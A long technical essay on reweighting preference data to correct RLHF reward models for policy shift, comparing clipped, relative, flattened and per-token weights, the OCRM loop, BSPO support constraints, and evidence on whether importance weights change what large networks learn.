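Relative weights come from Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*. They put a mixture of both distributions in the denominator. In the notation of Ackermann and colleagues,

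$$w_{\text{rel}}=\frac{P_i}{\alpha P_1+(1-\alpha)P_i}=\frac{w}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,w}.$$

The result stays below $1/(1-\alpha)$ for any $w$, so the cap is 10 at $\alpha=0.9$. Yamada and colleagues attach $\alpha$ to the other distribution, so their cap is $1/\alpha$. Copying $\alpha=0.9$ into their formula would lower the cap to 1.11 and remove nearly all of the correction.

Putting a mixture in the denominator was originally meant to make ratios easier to estimate. Yamada and colleagues show that the accuracy of an estimated divergence depends on the ratio's largest value, which can be infinite even for two normal distributions. The mixture puts a finite cap on the ratio, and their convergence guarantee improves as the cap falls.

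Relative weights are exact importance weights if the labelled pairs come from the mixture. With $\alpha=0.9$, this requires annotators to label pairs from the current policy for a tenth of the dataset. In the example, 10,000 pairs collected this way would count as about 1,780 instead of 180, without bias, but most of the gain would come from the 1,000 new labels, which would count as 1,000 on their own. If all the pairs are old, relative weights are biased because they target the weighted harmonic mean of the two distributions, which is small wherever either distribution is small.

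Flattening raises the weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$w_{\text{flat}}=w^{\eta}.$$

The target is then proportional to $P_1^{1-\eta}P_i^{\eta}$, a geometric mean. With $\eta=0.5$, the reward model trains as if the policy wrote 33% terse, 44% detailed and 23% padded responses. (In their language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues combine relative weights with flattening, at a power of 0.001.)

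The table compares the remedies in the example. The last column is for a hypothetical reward model whose average loss is 0.4 on pairs without a padded response, 0.6 on pairs with one and 1.2 on pairs with two. Its true loss on the current policy's pairs is then 0.78.

| Weights | Effective size | Share of padded–padded pairs | Share of pairs with any padded response | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
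| Equal | 100% | 0.25% | 10% | 0.42 |
| Exact | 1.8% | 36% | 84% | 0.78 |
| Clipped at 10 | 10.6% | 3.8% | 76% | 0.57 |
| Relative, $\alpha=0.9$ | 16% | 4.8% | 65% | 0.56 |
| Flattened, $\eta=0.5$ | 30% | 5.4% | 41% | 0.52 |

At these settings, flattening does best of the three remedies on effective size and on weight given to padded–padded pairs (second and third columns). But it also leaves the most weight on pairs without any padding, so its loss estimate is the least accurate. A cap leaves moderate weights unchanged, whereas flattening shrinks all the weights.

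More data reduces the noise from exact weights but not the bias from clipping. If the losses on individual pairs vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.5, exact weights estimate the loss with a standard error of about 0.05 from 10,000 pairs, while clipping still has a bias of 0.21. Clipping has the smaller total error only below roughly 500 pairs. This comparison applies to measuring the loss of one finished reward model after a small shift. Fitting a network with a billion parameters probably takes far more than 180 effective pairs, and real shifts are much larger.

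For large shifts there is a simple rule for how much flattening can preserve. Suppose again that the log-weights are normal. Let $K$ be the KL divergence of the current policy's pairs from the data policy's. Flattening with power $\eta$ leaves an effective fraction of $e^{-2\eta^2K}$, and the flattened target lies $\eta^2K$ nats from the data. Eliminating $\eta$ gives

$$\text{KL of the flattened target}=\tfrac12\log\frac{N}{n_{\text{eff}}}.$$

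A developer who wants 278,496 pairs to count as at least 1,000 can correct for at most 2.8 nats of shift per pair, or 1.4 per response. This limit is the same whether the policy has moved 5 nats or 50.

In the length example, the data policy's answers average 70 words and the late policy's average 136. With exact weights, the theoretical effective fraction would be about $10^{-17}$. To keep an effective sample size of 10%, the weights can be raised to a power of at most 0.24, which corrects the reward model for a policy that averages 86 words. That is closer to the late policy, but the length-only reward model would still score longer answers higher there, when the late policy needs a reward that favors shorter ones.

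### Normalizing the weights

Self-normalization divides each weight by the average weight. Over a whole dataset this changes only the value of the loss, which matters when comparing reward models on different sets of pairs. The normalized estimate always lies between the smallest and the largest recorded loss. In the example with 10,000 pairs and exact weights, normalizing reduces the standard error of the estimated loss from about 0.09 to 0.05. It also introduces a bias that shrinks as the dataset grows.

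Normalizing doesn't reduce the number of pairs needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove nearly the same threshold for the normalized estimate, and their proof that this many pairs are necessary shows how the estimate fails with fewer. The current policy seldom writes pairs whose weight is well below what is typical of it. But a dataset far smaller than $e^L$ usually contains only such pairs, so the normalized estimate of how often the policy writes them is 100%. The unnormalized estimate would at least have been visibly too small.

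Normalizing over a mini-batch, the small group of pairs used for one training step, is convenient because it keeps the step size the same from batch to batch. But it also makes every batch count equally, however much total weight the batch contains. With 64 pairs per batch, 85% of batches in the example contain no padded–padded pair, and the weights of their other pairs are scaled up to make up the full total. In a batch that does contain one, that pair gets about 78% of the weight. Its share cannot exceed 100%, so these batches cannot make up for the ones without a padded–padded pair. Averaged over batches, the padded–padded share is 12% instead of 36%.

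Normalizing weights within each batch therefore acts as a hidden form of clipping, and its strength depends on the batch size, which developers usually choose to suit their hardware. With 1,024 pairs per batch the share would be 33%, and with one pair per batch every weight would be 1. To avoid this, a developer can divide every weight by the dataset's average weight, computed once before training. The effective sample size still stays at 1.8%, and the occasional weight of 144 can cause a very large training step. Many training programs limit the size of such steps, which again reduces the influence of the heaviest pairs.

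### Averaging over tokens

An obvious way to tame the extreme ratios of long responses is to divide the summed log-ratio by the number of tokens $T$:

$$w_{\text{token}}(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_i(t_k\mid x,t_{<k})}{\pi_1(t_k\mid x,t_{<k})}\right)=\rho(x,y)^{1/T}.$$

Taking the geometric mean of the token ratios flattens the importance weight, because it raises the product of the ratios to the power 1/T, where T is the number of tokens in the response. For a response of 400 tokens, the power is 0.0025.

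If terse, detailed and padded responses have 50, 150 and 400 tokens, taking the per-token geometric mean changes their weights from 0.17, 0.86 and 12 to 0.965, 0.999 and 1.006. The effective sample size is then 99.9% of the actual size, but padded–padded pairs hold 0.26% of the weight, compared with 0.25% when all pairs count equally. The method therefore removes almost all of the variance caused by weighting, but also almost all of the correction.

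A fixed power always gives the largest weight to the response that the policy has moved toward most, but a power that varies with length can reverse this order. A 50-token response that has become 2.7 times as likely gets a weight of 1.02, more than a 400-token response that has become 12 times as likely. Padded responses are long, so the method is weakest on the responses that the correction is meant for.

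Ackermann and colleagues suggest the geometric mean as a guideline for choosing the power. They say a power of 0.001 approximates it because their chatbot responses have 106 tokens. But the geometric mean would need a power of 1/106, or 0.0094, for each response, or 0.0047 if the mean runs over the tokens of both responses in a pair. Their power is about five to nine times smaller, so it shrinks the weights further toward 1.

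### Choosing the strength

In the linear regressions that Zhang and colleagues analyze, raising the weights to a power $\lambda$ below 1 can leave a misspecified model with the wrong coefficients at any sample size, so the reason to do it is to reduce the variance of the fit. This variance comes from label noise and the model's own misfit, both multiplied by the square of the flattened weight. It shrinks as the number of examples grows, so the best power depends on the size of the dataset as well as on the shift. In one of their examples, the best power lies strictly between 0 and 1.

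Importance-weighted cross-validation is the most direct way to choose the power $\lambda$. The developer splits the old pairs into, say, five parts, trains a reward model on four of them with the weights raised to $\lambda$, and measures its loss on the fifth. The held-out loss always uses the exact weights, so that every power is judged against the same target. After repeating this for every part and every candidate power, the developer keeps the power with the lowest average loss.

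The procedure is almost unbiased, but it has the same noise that flattening was meant to remove. In the example, each held-out part has 2,000 pairs, of which about five are padded–padded and carry 36% of the score. All five parts together have an effective sample size of only 180 pairs. Under the assumptions above, the standard error of the loss is about 0.05. Comparing the reward models on the same held-out pairs cancels some of this error, but the losses for two neighbouring powers may well differ by less than the error that remains. After a shift of 20 nats, the score would depend on one or two pairs.

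The criterion in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* needs no held-out data. It is a version of the Akaike information criterion, which adds a penalty to the training loss because a model fits its own training data too well. Shimodaira's version computes the training loss with exact weights and estimates the penalty from the slopes and curvature of the loss. The curvature is a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, so for a reward model with a billion parameters it has $10^{18}$ entries and a developer would have to approximate it. The derivation also assumes a dataset that is large relative to the model. The exact weights in the training loss make this criterion noisy as well.

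Both methods select a single power. Zhang and colleagues instead propose fitting the model with several powers between 0 and 1 and averaging the results, choosing the averaging weights from labelled old examples and unlabelled new inputs. They prove that if the model is misspecified, the average eventually predicts as well as the best possible combination of the fits. If the model is correctly specified, a penalty that grows with the sample moves nearly all the averaging weight to the unweighted fit. The developer therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether the model is misspecified. In the paper's simulations and one application to real data, the average often did better than rules that select one power.

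These results are for linear models with a fixed number of features and squared error. A version for reward models would train one network for each power and average their scores. At the 42 minutes per reward model that Ackermann and colleagues report, training networks for five powers would take three and a half hours before every stage of policy training, which is longer than the stage itself. The averaging weights would also have to be based on an estimate of the loss on the current policy's responses, and that estimate again depends on the few old pairs that resemble those responses.

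Labelling new pairs of responses from the current policy would solve the problem. In the example, fewer than 200 of these pairs would give as precise an estimate of a reward model's loss as all 10,000 old pairs with exact weights, and the advantage grows with the size of the shift. Ackermann and colleagues could compare their settings by the gold score of the finished policies. A developer who relies on human annotators has no such score and must guess the strength or pay for new comparisons. A few hundred may be enough, since choosing one number takes far fewer labels than fitting a reward model.

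## Which outputs should the reward model be corrected toward?

Developers clip or flatten importance weights because few old comparisons resemble what the policy now writes, and this pulls the target back toward the old data. Even with unlimited comparisons, they would have to choose a target. The obvious choice is the current policy's outputs, but they could also choose a mixture of old and current outputs, the outputs the policy will be writing by the next correction, or the worst case among all distributions near the data.

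### The current policy

Ackermann and colleagues chose this target because each policy update needs accurate scores for the policy's current outputs. That argument covers a single update, but in practice each corrected reward model has to guide many updates.

The length example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the policy now averages 83 words, and the best length is still 100. A length-only reward model corrected to this policy has roughly the slope of the true reward at 83 words, so it favors longer answers, as it should. If the KL penalty counts from the current policy, training to convergence changes the average length $m$ by

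$$\frac{100-m}{2\beta}.$$

At $\beta=1$ the policy moves from 83 to 91.5 words, half the distance to the best length of 100. At $\beta=0.25$ it moves to 117 words, as far above the best length as it was below, and the next corrected model moves it back to 83. With an even weaker penalty, every stage ends further from 100 words than it began, although each reward model was accurate on the outputs it was corrected toward.

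Tang and colleagues' bound describes the same problem. An exact correction replaces the reward model's training distribution with the current policy's responses, so the coverage coefficient is 1 at the start of the stage. In the length example, the coefficient equals $e^{\text{KL}}$, which is 1.65 after a move of 15 words and 13 after the move from 83 to 117 words. The bound on the reward model's average error therefore rises thirteenfold within one stage.

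A reward model that fits only current outputs can also lose accuracy on old ones. Suppose the policy has almost stopped writing terse answers. Pairs that contain terse answers then have almost no weight, so the retrained model can give those answers nearly any score without noticeably increasing its loss. If that score happens to be high, PPO will reinforce the few terse answers that the policy still writes.

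### Mixtures, forecasts and worst cases

A mixture target guards against this forgetting. If a fraction $a$ of the target pairs comes from the current policy and the rest from the data policy, the weight is

$$w_a=(1-a)+a\,w,$$

where $w$ is the exact weight. (The relative weights of the previous section put the mixture in the denominator instead, which gives a different target.) With $a=0.5$ in the example with terse, detailed and padded responses, no pair's weight falls below 0.5. Terse–terse pairs keep 18% of the total weight instead of 1%, and padded–padded pairs get 18% instead of 36%. The effective sample size rises from 1.8% to 6.8%.

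The mixture also limits the coverage coefficient. The current policy's density ratio to the mixture can't exceed $1/a$, so the coefficient is at most $1/\sqrt a$. With equal shares, it is at most 1.41 for both the old and current policies. However, a misspecified model has to compromise between the two policies. If a length-only model gives equal weight to answers averaging 70 words and answers averaging 136, it gets nearly opposite slopes from the two halves. These largely cancel, so the model gives the policy little guidance toward longer or shorter answers.

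Correcting the reward model toward the policy's future outputs addresses the overshoot. In the length example, the ideal slope for a stage is the true reward's slope at the length where the stage ends. Starting from 83 words with $\beta=0.25$, this slope takes the policy to 94 words, which is the best trade-off between the true reward and the penalty. But the end point depends on the reward model, which the developer has not yet trained. Training a provisional policy, weighting the old pairs toward its outputs, and rerunning the stage from a saved checkpoint makes matters worse here. The provisional run ends at 117 words, where the slope is negative, and the rerun would end at 49. A shorter stage or a stronger penalty is safer because it keeps the end of the stage close to the start.

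Distributionally robust training makes no forecast. It minimizes the largest loss that any distribution $q$ within a given distance of the data can produce:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q:\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,P_1)\le K}\;\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell_\theta].$$

The worst-case distribution weights each pair in proportion to $e^{\ell_\theta/\tau}$, with a smaller $\tau$ for a larger radius $K$. These weights depend on the loss rather than a density ratio, so the method works even when the data policy is unknown.

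A simpler version caps every weight at 10, which makes the worst case the average loss over the worst tenth of the pairs. The previous section's hypothetical reward model has a loss that rises with the number of padded responses in a pair. If pairs with the same number of padded responses all have the same loss, nearly all of the worst tenth contain padding, and their average loss is 0.61. That is closer to the true loss on the current policy's pairs, 0.78, than the unweighted 0.42. The method gives the padded pairs more weight only because the model does badly on them. If annotators had labelled some terse pairs at random, those pairs could have the highest losses and get the weight instead.

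The radius is also a problem, because at $K=12.5$ nats the worst-case distribution can put all its weight on a single pair out of 278,496. Ackermann and colleagues' policies moved by tens of nats, so a radius large enough to include them would also allow almost any other reweighting of the data.

### The OCRM loop

Ackermann and colleagues call their method off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM). It aims at the current policy but updates the target only occasionally. The developer starts with the supervised model $\pi_1$ and a fixed set of labelled pairs, then repeats these steps for $i=1,\dots,m$:

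1. Compute the weight of every recorded pair from its probabilities under $\pi_i$ and $\pi_1$. In the first round the two policies are the same, so every weight is 1.
2. Train a reward model on all the pairs with these weights.
3. Make $\pi_i$ the reference for the KL penalty.
4. Run PPO against the new reward model until the policy has generated $k$ responses. The result is $\pi_{i+1}$.
5. Reset the value network and the optimizer.

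Most of the experiments use $k=100{,}000$ and $m=2$ or 3. With $m=3$, the loop trains three reward models, two of them on reweighted pairs. The denominator of the weights is always $\pi_1$, because the recorded pairs never change. The weights therefore have to correct for the policy's entire shift from $\pi_1$, even though the KL penalty measures only the shift since the previous stage.

The penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. A corrected model should be most accurate near $\pi_i$, so in step 3 Ackermann and colleagues measure distance from there. Moving the reference also weakens the penalty over a whole run. In the length example with $\beta=1$, repeated correction with the reference fixed at 70 words would settle near an average of 80 words, but with a moving reference the average keeps approaching 100. This is an improvement as long as the corrections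 are right. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests, moving the reference raised scores even without weights, so it is a rival explanation for OCRM's gains.

Step 5 is necessary because PPO compares a response's reward with the value network's prediction of it. Two reward models can agree on every comparison between responses and still differ by a constant on each prompt, so predictions learned from the old model may be wrong for the new one. The optimizer (AdamW) also keeps running averages of past gradients, which were computed using the old reward.

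### How long should a stage be?

In theory, stages should be short, with a new reward model after every update. But longer stages did better when Ackermann and colleagues tested stage lengths $k$ of 10,000, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 samples, using a 1-billion-parameter model on summarization and one random seed. Longer stages gave a higher final gold score and a higher gold score at the same KL divergence from the initial policy, and the shortest stage did much worse than the others. Shorter stages did better only early in training, which may matter to a developer who can run only a few PPO updates. Ackermann and colleagues recommend training until the policy converges on the current reward model.

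They suspect the freshly reset value network. Its loss was high for about the first 20,000 samples of a stage, and poor value predictions lead to poor advantage estimates. This inaccurate phase takes up a fifth of each stage at $k=100{,}000$, and at $k=10{,}000$ the next reset comes before it ends.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Shorter stages also move the KL reference more often. Over 300,000 samples, the policy gets 30 reference points at $k=10{,}000$ and three at $k=100{,}000$, so the runs differ both in how tightly the penalty constrains the policy and in how often the value network starts over. Training the new value network for a while before resuming policy updates would separate the two effects, as would repeating the comparison with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which estimates advantages from several responses to the same prompt and needs no value network.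 Ackermann and colleagues used GRPO for their largest model, but their comparison of stage lengths used PPO. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often reweighting itself is worth doing.

### Which policy is the current one?

A language model's policy depends on its sampling settings as well as its weights. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), the documentation of a reinforcement learning library, distinguishes the policy that generates the data from the one being trained. The two can differ even with identical weights, for example if they run at different numerical precision.

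The temperature can also differ. Ackermann and colleagues used 1.0 for the labelled pairs, 0.7 for the responses in PPO, and 0.01 for the outputs they evaluated. At temperature $\tau$, a token with probability $p$ gets a probability proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$. The table extends the earlier example of an untrained model that chooses 50 times between a token with probability 0.8 and one with probability 0.2. The numerator of the density ratio uses each temperature in turn, and the denominator uses 1.0.

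| Temperature of the numerator | Probability of the likelier token | Ratio if the response takes it 50 times | Ratio if it takes it 40 times | Effective share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 110 | 0.29 | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | nearly 1 | 70,000 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

A typical recorded response contains the more likely token at about 40 positions. At a temperature of 0.7, exact weights would reduce the effective sample size from 278,496 pairs to about 6,200 before any policy training. The more likely token's ratio is only about 1.1, but Li calculates that ratios averaging 1.1 per token multiply to 13,780 over 100 tokens. In real text, many tokens are almost certain at any temperature, so the number of uncertain tokens affects the weight more than the length of the response does.

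The numerator should use temperature 0.7, since the reward model scores responses sampled at that temperature during PPO. Using 1.0 in both the numerator and the denominator gives much less extreme weights, but corrects the model toward more varied text than PPO produces. The difference between the two choices also persists as the policy changes. If training raises the probability of the more likely of two tokens from 0.8 to 0.9 at temperature 1.0, a response that picks that token 50 times has a ratio of about 360 with the numerator at 1.0 and about 8,400 with the numerator at 0.7.

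At a temperature of 0.01, the policy writes practically the same response every time. The reward model can't learn anything from comparing two such outputs, so the evaluation policy can't serve as the target of a pairwise loss. Ackermann and colleagues don't state which temperature they used for the ratios. The choice can hardly have mattered in their runs, because they raised the ratios to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of 110 into 1.005. A developer who uses stronger weights would have to decide which temperature to use.

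### Keeping the policy within the data

The opposite remedy leaves the reward model as it is and restricts the policy to text that the reward model can judge. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO). The reward model keeps its original output layer alongside the one that returns the score, and it learns to predict the next token in the preference data while it learns to score responses. A token counts as supported if its predicted probability, $b(t_k\mid x,t_{<k})$, exceeds a tiny threshold $\epsilon$.

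BSPO then changes what the value network learns. After each token, its training target is

$$V_{\text{target}}(x,t_{\le k})=\begin{cases}\text{the usual PPO target}&\text{if } b(t_k\mid x,t_{<k})>\epsilon,\\ V_{\min}&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $V_{\min}$ a constant at the bottom of the value range. An unsupported token thus looks like a step toward the worst possible outcome, and PPO makes it less likely. For a policy that uses only supported tokens, the values are the same as in ordinary training. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the method improves the policy at every step until it reaches the best policy within the support. A KL penalty, by contrast, charges for every move away from the initial model, including moves toward text that the reward model judges well.

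The experiment used a gold model built on Llama 3 8B, which relabelled 30,000 pairs, and proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B. Responses that the policy wrote during training were paired with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model on the better response in 75.9% of the pairs with only supported tokens, about as often as on the test set, but in only 58.1% of those with unsupported tokens, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew during training, so some of this gap may come from harder optimization against the proxy rather than from unfamiliar text.

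With BSPO, the gold score kept rising for all three proxies, while most of the five baselines overoptimized. The baselines included PPO with and without a KL penalty and two ways of combining several reward models. BSPO also avoided overoptimization at KL divergences where the gold score had already begun to fall in runs with a KL penalty. This is good evidence that distance from the initial model is a poor measure of where a reward model fails.

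BSPO has practical advantages over reweighting. It doesn't need the data policy's probabilities, since it learns $b$ from the preference data, and its yes-or-no decision per token is far less sensitive to small errors than a product of hundreds of ratios. It can also help where the old data contain nothing to reweight, because it can penalize a trick's first token when that token almost never occurs in the data.

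But a token-by-token test misses drift that consists of ordinary tokens. In the length example, the data policy often continues where it could have stopped, so every token of a long answer may be supported. If the reward model wrongly favors longer answers, the policy could still drift to an average of 136 words. Reweighting can correct that error if the old data include enough long answers. BSPO's restriction also rules out good responses that the data lack. Dai and colleagues add that if policy training uses prompts unlike those in the preference data, the reward model may be unable to judge any response reliably.

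## Do weights change what a large neural network learns?

Reweighting can help only if it changes the scores that the reward model ends up giving. It does for the length-only model, which has to compromise between pairs. A network with billions of parameters may not have to. Suppose some setting of its parameters gives the preferred response a much higher score in every recorded pair. The Bradley–Terry loss $\ell_i$ of each pair is then close to zero, and so is the total

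$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\ell_i$$

for any positive weights of reasonable size. Upweighting a pair that the network already fits leaves almost nothing to correct.

A network that fits its whole training set like this interpolates the data. Interpolation differs from correct specification, the case in which Shimodaira showed that weights are unnecessary. An interpolating network also fits the annotators' mistakes, and it can be wrong about responses it hasn't seen. The weights may have no effect on it even when its errors badly need correcting.

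### Cats, dogs and 1,000 epochs

Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* by training a convolutional network for 1,000 epochs to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs. They multiplied the loss on one class by a constant, with ratios from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs, and tracked the share of test images that the network classified as dogs.

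Early in training the weights shifted this share a lot. The shift then shrank, and for most ratios the network ended up indistinguishable from an unweighted one. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, while 78% of runs that differed only in their random seed agreed. (Each weighted model's label was a majority vote over nine runs, which makes agreement easier, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

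Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels to test whether the weights had little effect only because the labels were clean. The weights still had little effect, because the network could memorize the flipped labels too. Removing images of one class did change the predictions, and upweighting the remaining images of that class didn't undo the change. Removing an image is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, which the argument about positive weights doesn't cover.

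An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved part of the effect of importance weighting, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. A residual network also kept some of the effect after 1,000 epochs, but only with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy that the size of a correction for distribution shift would depend on the strength of a penalty that has nothing to do with the shift, and they asked how anyone should choose that strength.

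They also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The effect of the weights faded here as well, but the predictions of the most heavily weighted models took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, and at that length the weights still mattered.

### Why the effect fades

The Bradley–Terry loss is the logistic loss applied to a score difference, and its tail is exponential: once the preferred response leads by $m$ points, the loss is about $e^{-m}$. A weight then does the same as a shift in the lead, since

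$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

A pair with a weight of 144 affects the parameters as much as an unweighted pair whose reward margin is 5 points smaller. That difference is large when margins are around 1 and very small when they are around 500.

This example uses two recorded pairs that share no features and have weights 1 and 144, and a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Under gradient descent in small steps, each pair's lead $m$ grows at the rate $w/(1+e^m)$, where $w$ is the pair's weight. A new pair of responses, A and B, has features that resemble the light pair's twice as strongly as the heavy pair's. The light pair's label favors A, and the heavy pair's favors B. The last column of the table gives A's lead over B. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

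| Training time | Lead in the pair with weight 1 | Lead in the pair with weight 144 | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.61 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 4.94 | −4.06 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 9.57 | −0.44 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 14.18 | +4.24 |

Without weights, the model would prefer A throughout training. Weighting makes it prefer B for a long time before it returns to A, although the heavily weighted pair's lead stays 5 points larger.

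Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved a general version in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. They assume that the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the parameters gets every training example right, and that all weights lie between $1/M$ and $M$. For a linear model, gradient descent then converges in direction to the max-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin on any training example as large as possible for a given parameter size. This solution is the same for all such weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that a weight of 3 is like having three copies of an example, and copies don't move the widest-margin boundary.

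The weights do affect how fast training converges to the max-margin direction. In the bound of Xu and colleagues, the distance from that direction shrinks like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving its value at 1,000 steps takes a million steps. The bound also grows with $M$. For exact density ratios after a large policy shift, $M$ is so large that the bound gives no useful guarantee at any realistic length of training. If part of the data can't be separated, the weights determine the solution on that part, however long training continues.

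*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the negative result to weights that change during training, including those used in distributionally robust training. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training. In the proof for linear models with squared error, every gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one parameter setting reachable in this way fits every label. Any weights that drive the training error to zero therefore lead to that same setting, which depends only on the inputs, the labels and the starting parameters. Very wide neural networks behave almost the same way.

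### Losses and penalties that keep the weights

Wang and colleagues blame the loss's exponential tail and replace it with a polynomial one, in which the loss falls like $1/m^{\alpha}$ as the lead $m$ grows. A weight then multiplies the lead instead of adding to it. With $\alpha=1$ and the two unrelated pairs above, the leads end up in proportion to the cube root of the weights, so the heavy pair's lead stays 5.2 times as large as the other's and the model keeps preferring B.

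They trained image classifiers to fit every training example, with ten random seeds per setting. The weighted polynomial loss beat the weighted cross-entropy loss on both datasets, by up to 9% in test accuracy. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 helped further. Flattening does the opposite, using a power below 1 to reduce noise when the weights already have their full effect. In a network that fits every training example, the weights have too little effect, so exaggerating them can help. The polynomial loss has a drawback for reward models, though, because a score difference would no longer be the log-odds of the annotator's choice.

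Regularization is the other way to keep the weights' influence, but the penalty has to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues show that if a wide network's regularized training error still falls below a small $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of the unweighted network by at most order $\sqrt\epsilon$. Early stopping also worsens the fit, and it made weighting more effective with both losses in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. Zhai and colleagues are less hopeful, and point to benchmarks of real applications in which reweighting methods brought no significant gain even with early stopping.

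### What newer work adds

Much of the recent work studies the early phase of training. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits apart by step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all of them by step 70. In a simplified, exactly solvable model, the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data. Distinctions among common classes are about $\sqrt R$ times as strong as those among rare classes, where $R$ is the ratio of common to rare class frequency. Weights remove the resulting delay but do not change the end point of training.

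In the padding example, pairs of two terse responses are 144 times as common as pairs of two padded ones. If preference pairs behaved like these digits, a network trained without weights would take about 12 times as long to learn to rank two padded responses as to rank two terse ones, and a short run might end before it does. This extrapolates from a model with four classes and squared error, and nobody has checked it on preference data.

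Learned weights can fall to exactly zero, which the negative theorems rule out. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) analyzes weights based on the loss on a small, clean set of examples. In its theory, the weights of mislabelled examples drop to zero early and stay there while the network learns the clean set. Once the loss on that set is nearly zero, it no longer guides the weights, and mislabelled examples can regain weight.

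The evidence for language models is thinner but more encouraging. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), the best weight for prompt tokens varied with the model, the training data and the benchmark, so loss weights change fine-tuned models at ordinary training lengths. However, those weights apply to positions within an example and don't shift emphasis between examples.

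The experiments of Driss and colleagues are much closer, because they put weights on whole preference pairs, and their larger reward models improved after a single weighted epoch. In another test, they learned a weighting function on 50,000 pairs to make the reward model rank whole chatbots as human voters do. They used it to weight all 92,000 training pairs and trained a reward model once. On chatbots held out from the fitting, the rank correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.648 to 0.915. This shows that weights can change what a fine-tuned reward model learns. But Driss and colleagues chose their weights by differentiating through training, so the weights were certain to suit it, whereas density ratios may not.

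### Reward models after one epoch

The strongest reason to expect weights to matter is that developers typically fine-tune a reward model for about one epoch. Each pair is new to the network during the first epoch, so the training loss is also a held-out loss, and the network can't lower it by memorizing. With exact density ratios, one weighted epoch is therefore a noisy version of training on the current policy's own pairs, and the theorems about infinite training don't apply to it.

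Noise in human labels should also help preserve the effect of weighting. If annotators choose the better response 75% of the time, the lowest expected loss is 0.56, and a network can go below it only by memorizing particular choices. Zhai and colleagues' theorem for wide networks with logistic loss applies only when the training loss is below 0.25. This protection would disappear over many epochs, as it did when Byrd and Lipton flipped labels, because a large network can learn noise if it sees the same pairs often enough.

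Experiments with a gold model differ from practice because their labels usually contain no noise, so a network could in principle separate all the pairs. In a long training run, the effect of the weights should fade sooner than with human labels. The difference is probably small after one epoch, but it is a reason to check results on weight strength before applying them to human data.

Other facts suggest that the weights will change the network without improving it. When 25 pairs carry 36% of the weight, the network fits them first, including any labeling mistakes. In a single pass, Adam also effectively clips extreme weights, even if the developer does not. Like the AdamW variant that Ackermann and colleagues use, it divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. At Adam's default settings, one gradient that dwarfs all the others moves a parameter by about 32 times the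 learning rate in total, whether the weight behind it was 1,000 or 1,000,000. That gradient also shrinks the steps that follow.

Drawing pairs at random in proportion to their weights, then weighting the drawn pairs equally, would avoid these spikes. In the padding example, 10,000 draws would include about 100 of the 3,600 terse–terse pairs and leave out the rest, and leaving examples out had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. But each of the 25 padded–padded pairs would be drawn about 144 times, so the network could memorize them, and the pairs that matter most would lose the advantage of a single pass.

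A reward model starts from a pretrained language model that already represents length, tone and much else. Zhai and colleagues suggest a better starting point as one way to cope with shift, because the starting point affects where training ends and the weights don't. If the pretrained features let a network learn from terse and detailed answers what is wrong with padding, the unweighted model will already score the current policy's responses correctly. Ge and colleagues' claim that large models are approximately correctly specified implies the same. Training for one epoch on noisy labels makes it likely that weights have an effect, but pretraining makes it less likely that the effect is needed. Both points are inferences, since no experiment described so far has varied the length of reward model training with density-ratio weights.

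Such an experiment would be easy to run with a gold model. The developer trains reward models on the same old pairs with no weights, with exact ratios, and with flattened ratios, saving a checkpoint every few hundred steps until well past the first epoch. At each checkpoint, the developer measures training loss and accuracy on both new pairs from the current policy and held-out old pairs. If the weights work as they do in image classifiers, the weighted model's advantage on the policy's pairs should peak early and shrink as the training loss approaches zero. The advantage should last longer if labels are drawn from Bradley–Terry probabilities than if they always favor the response with the higher gold score.

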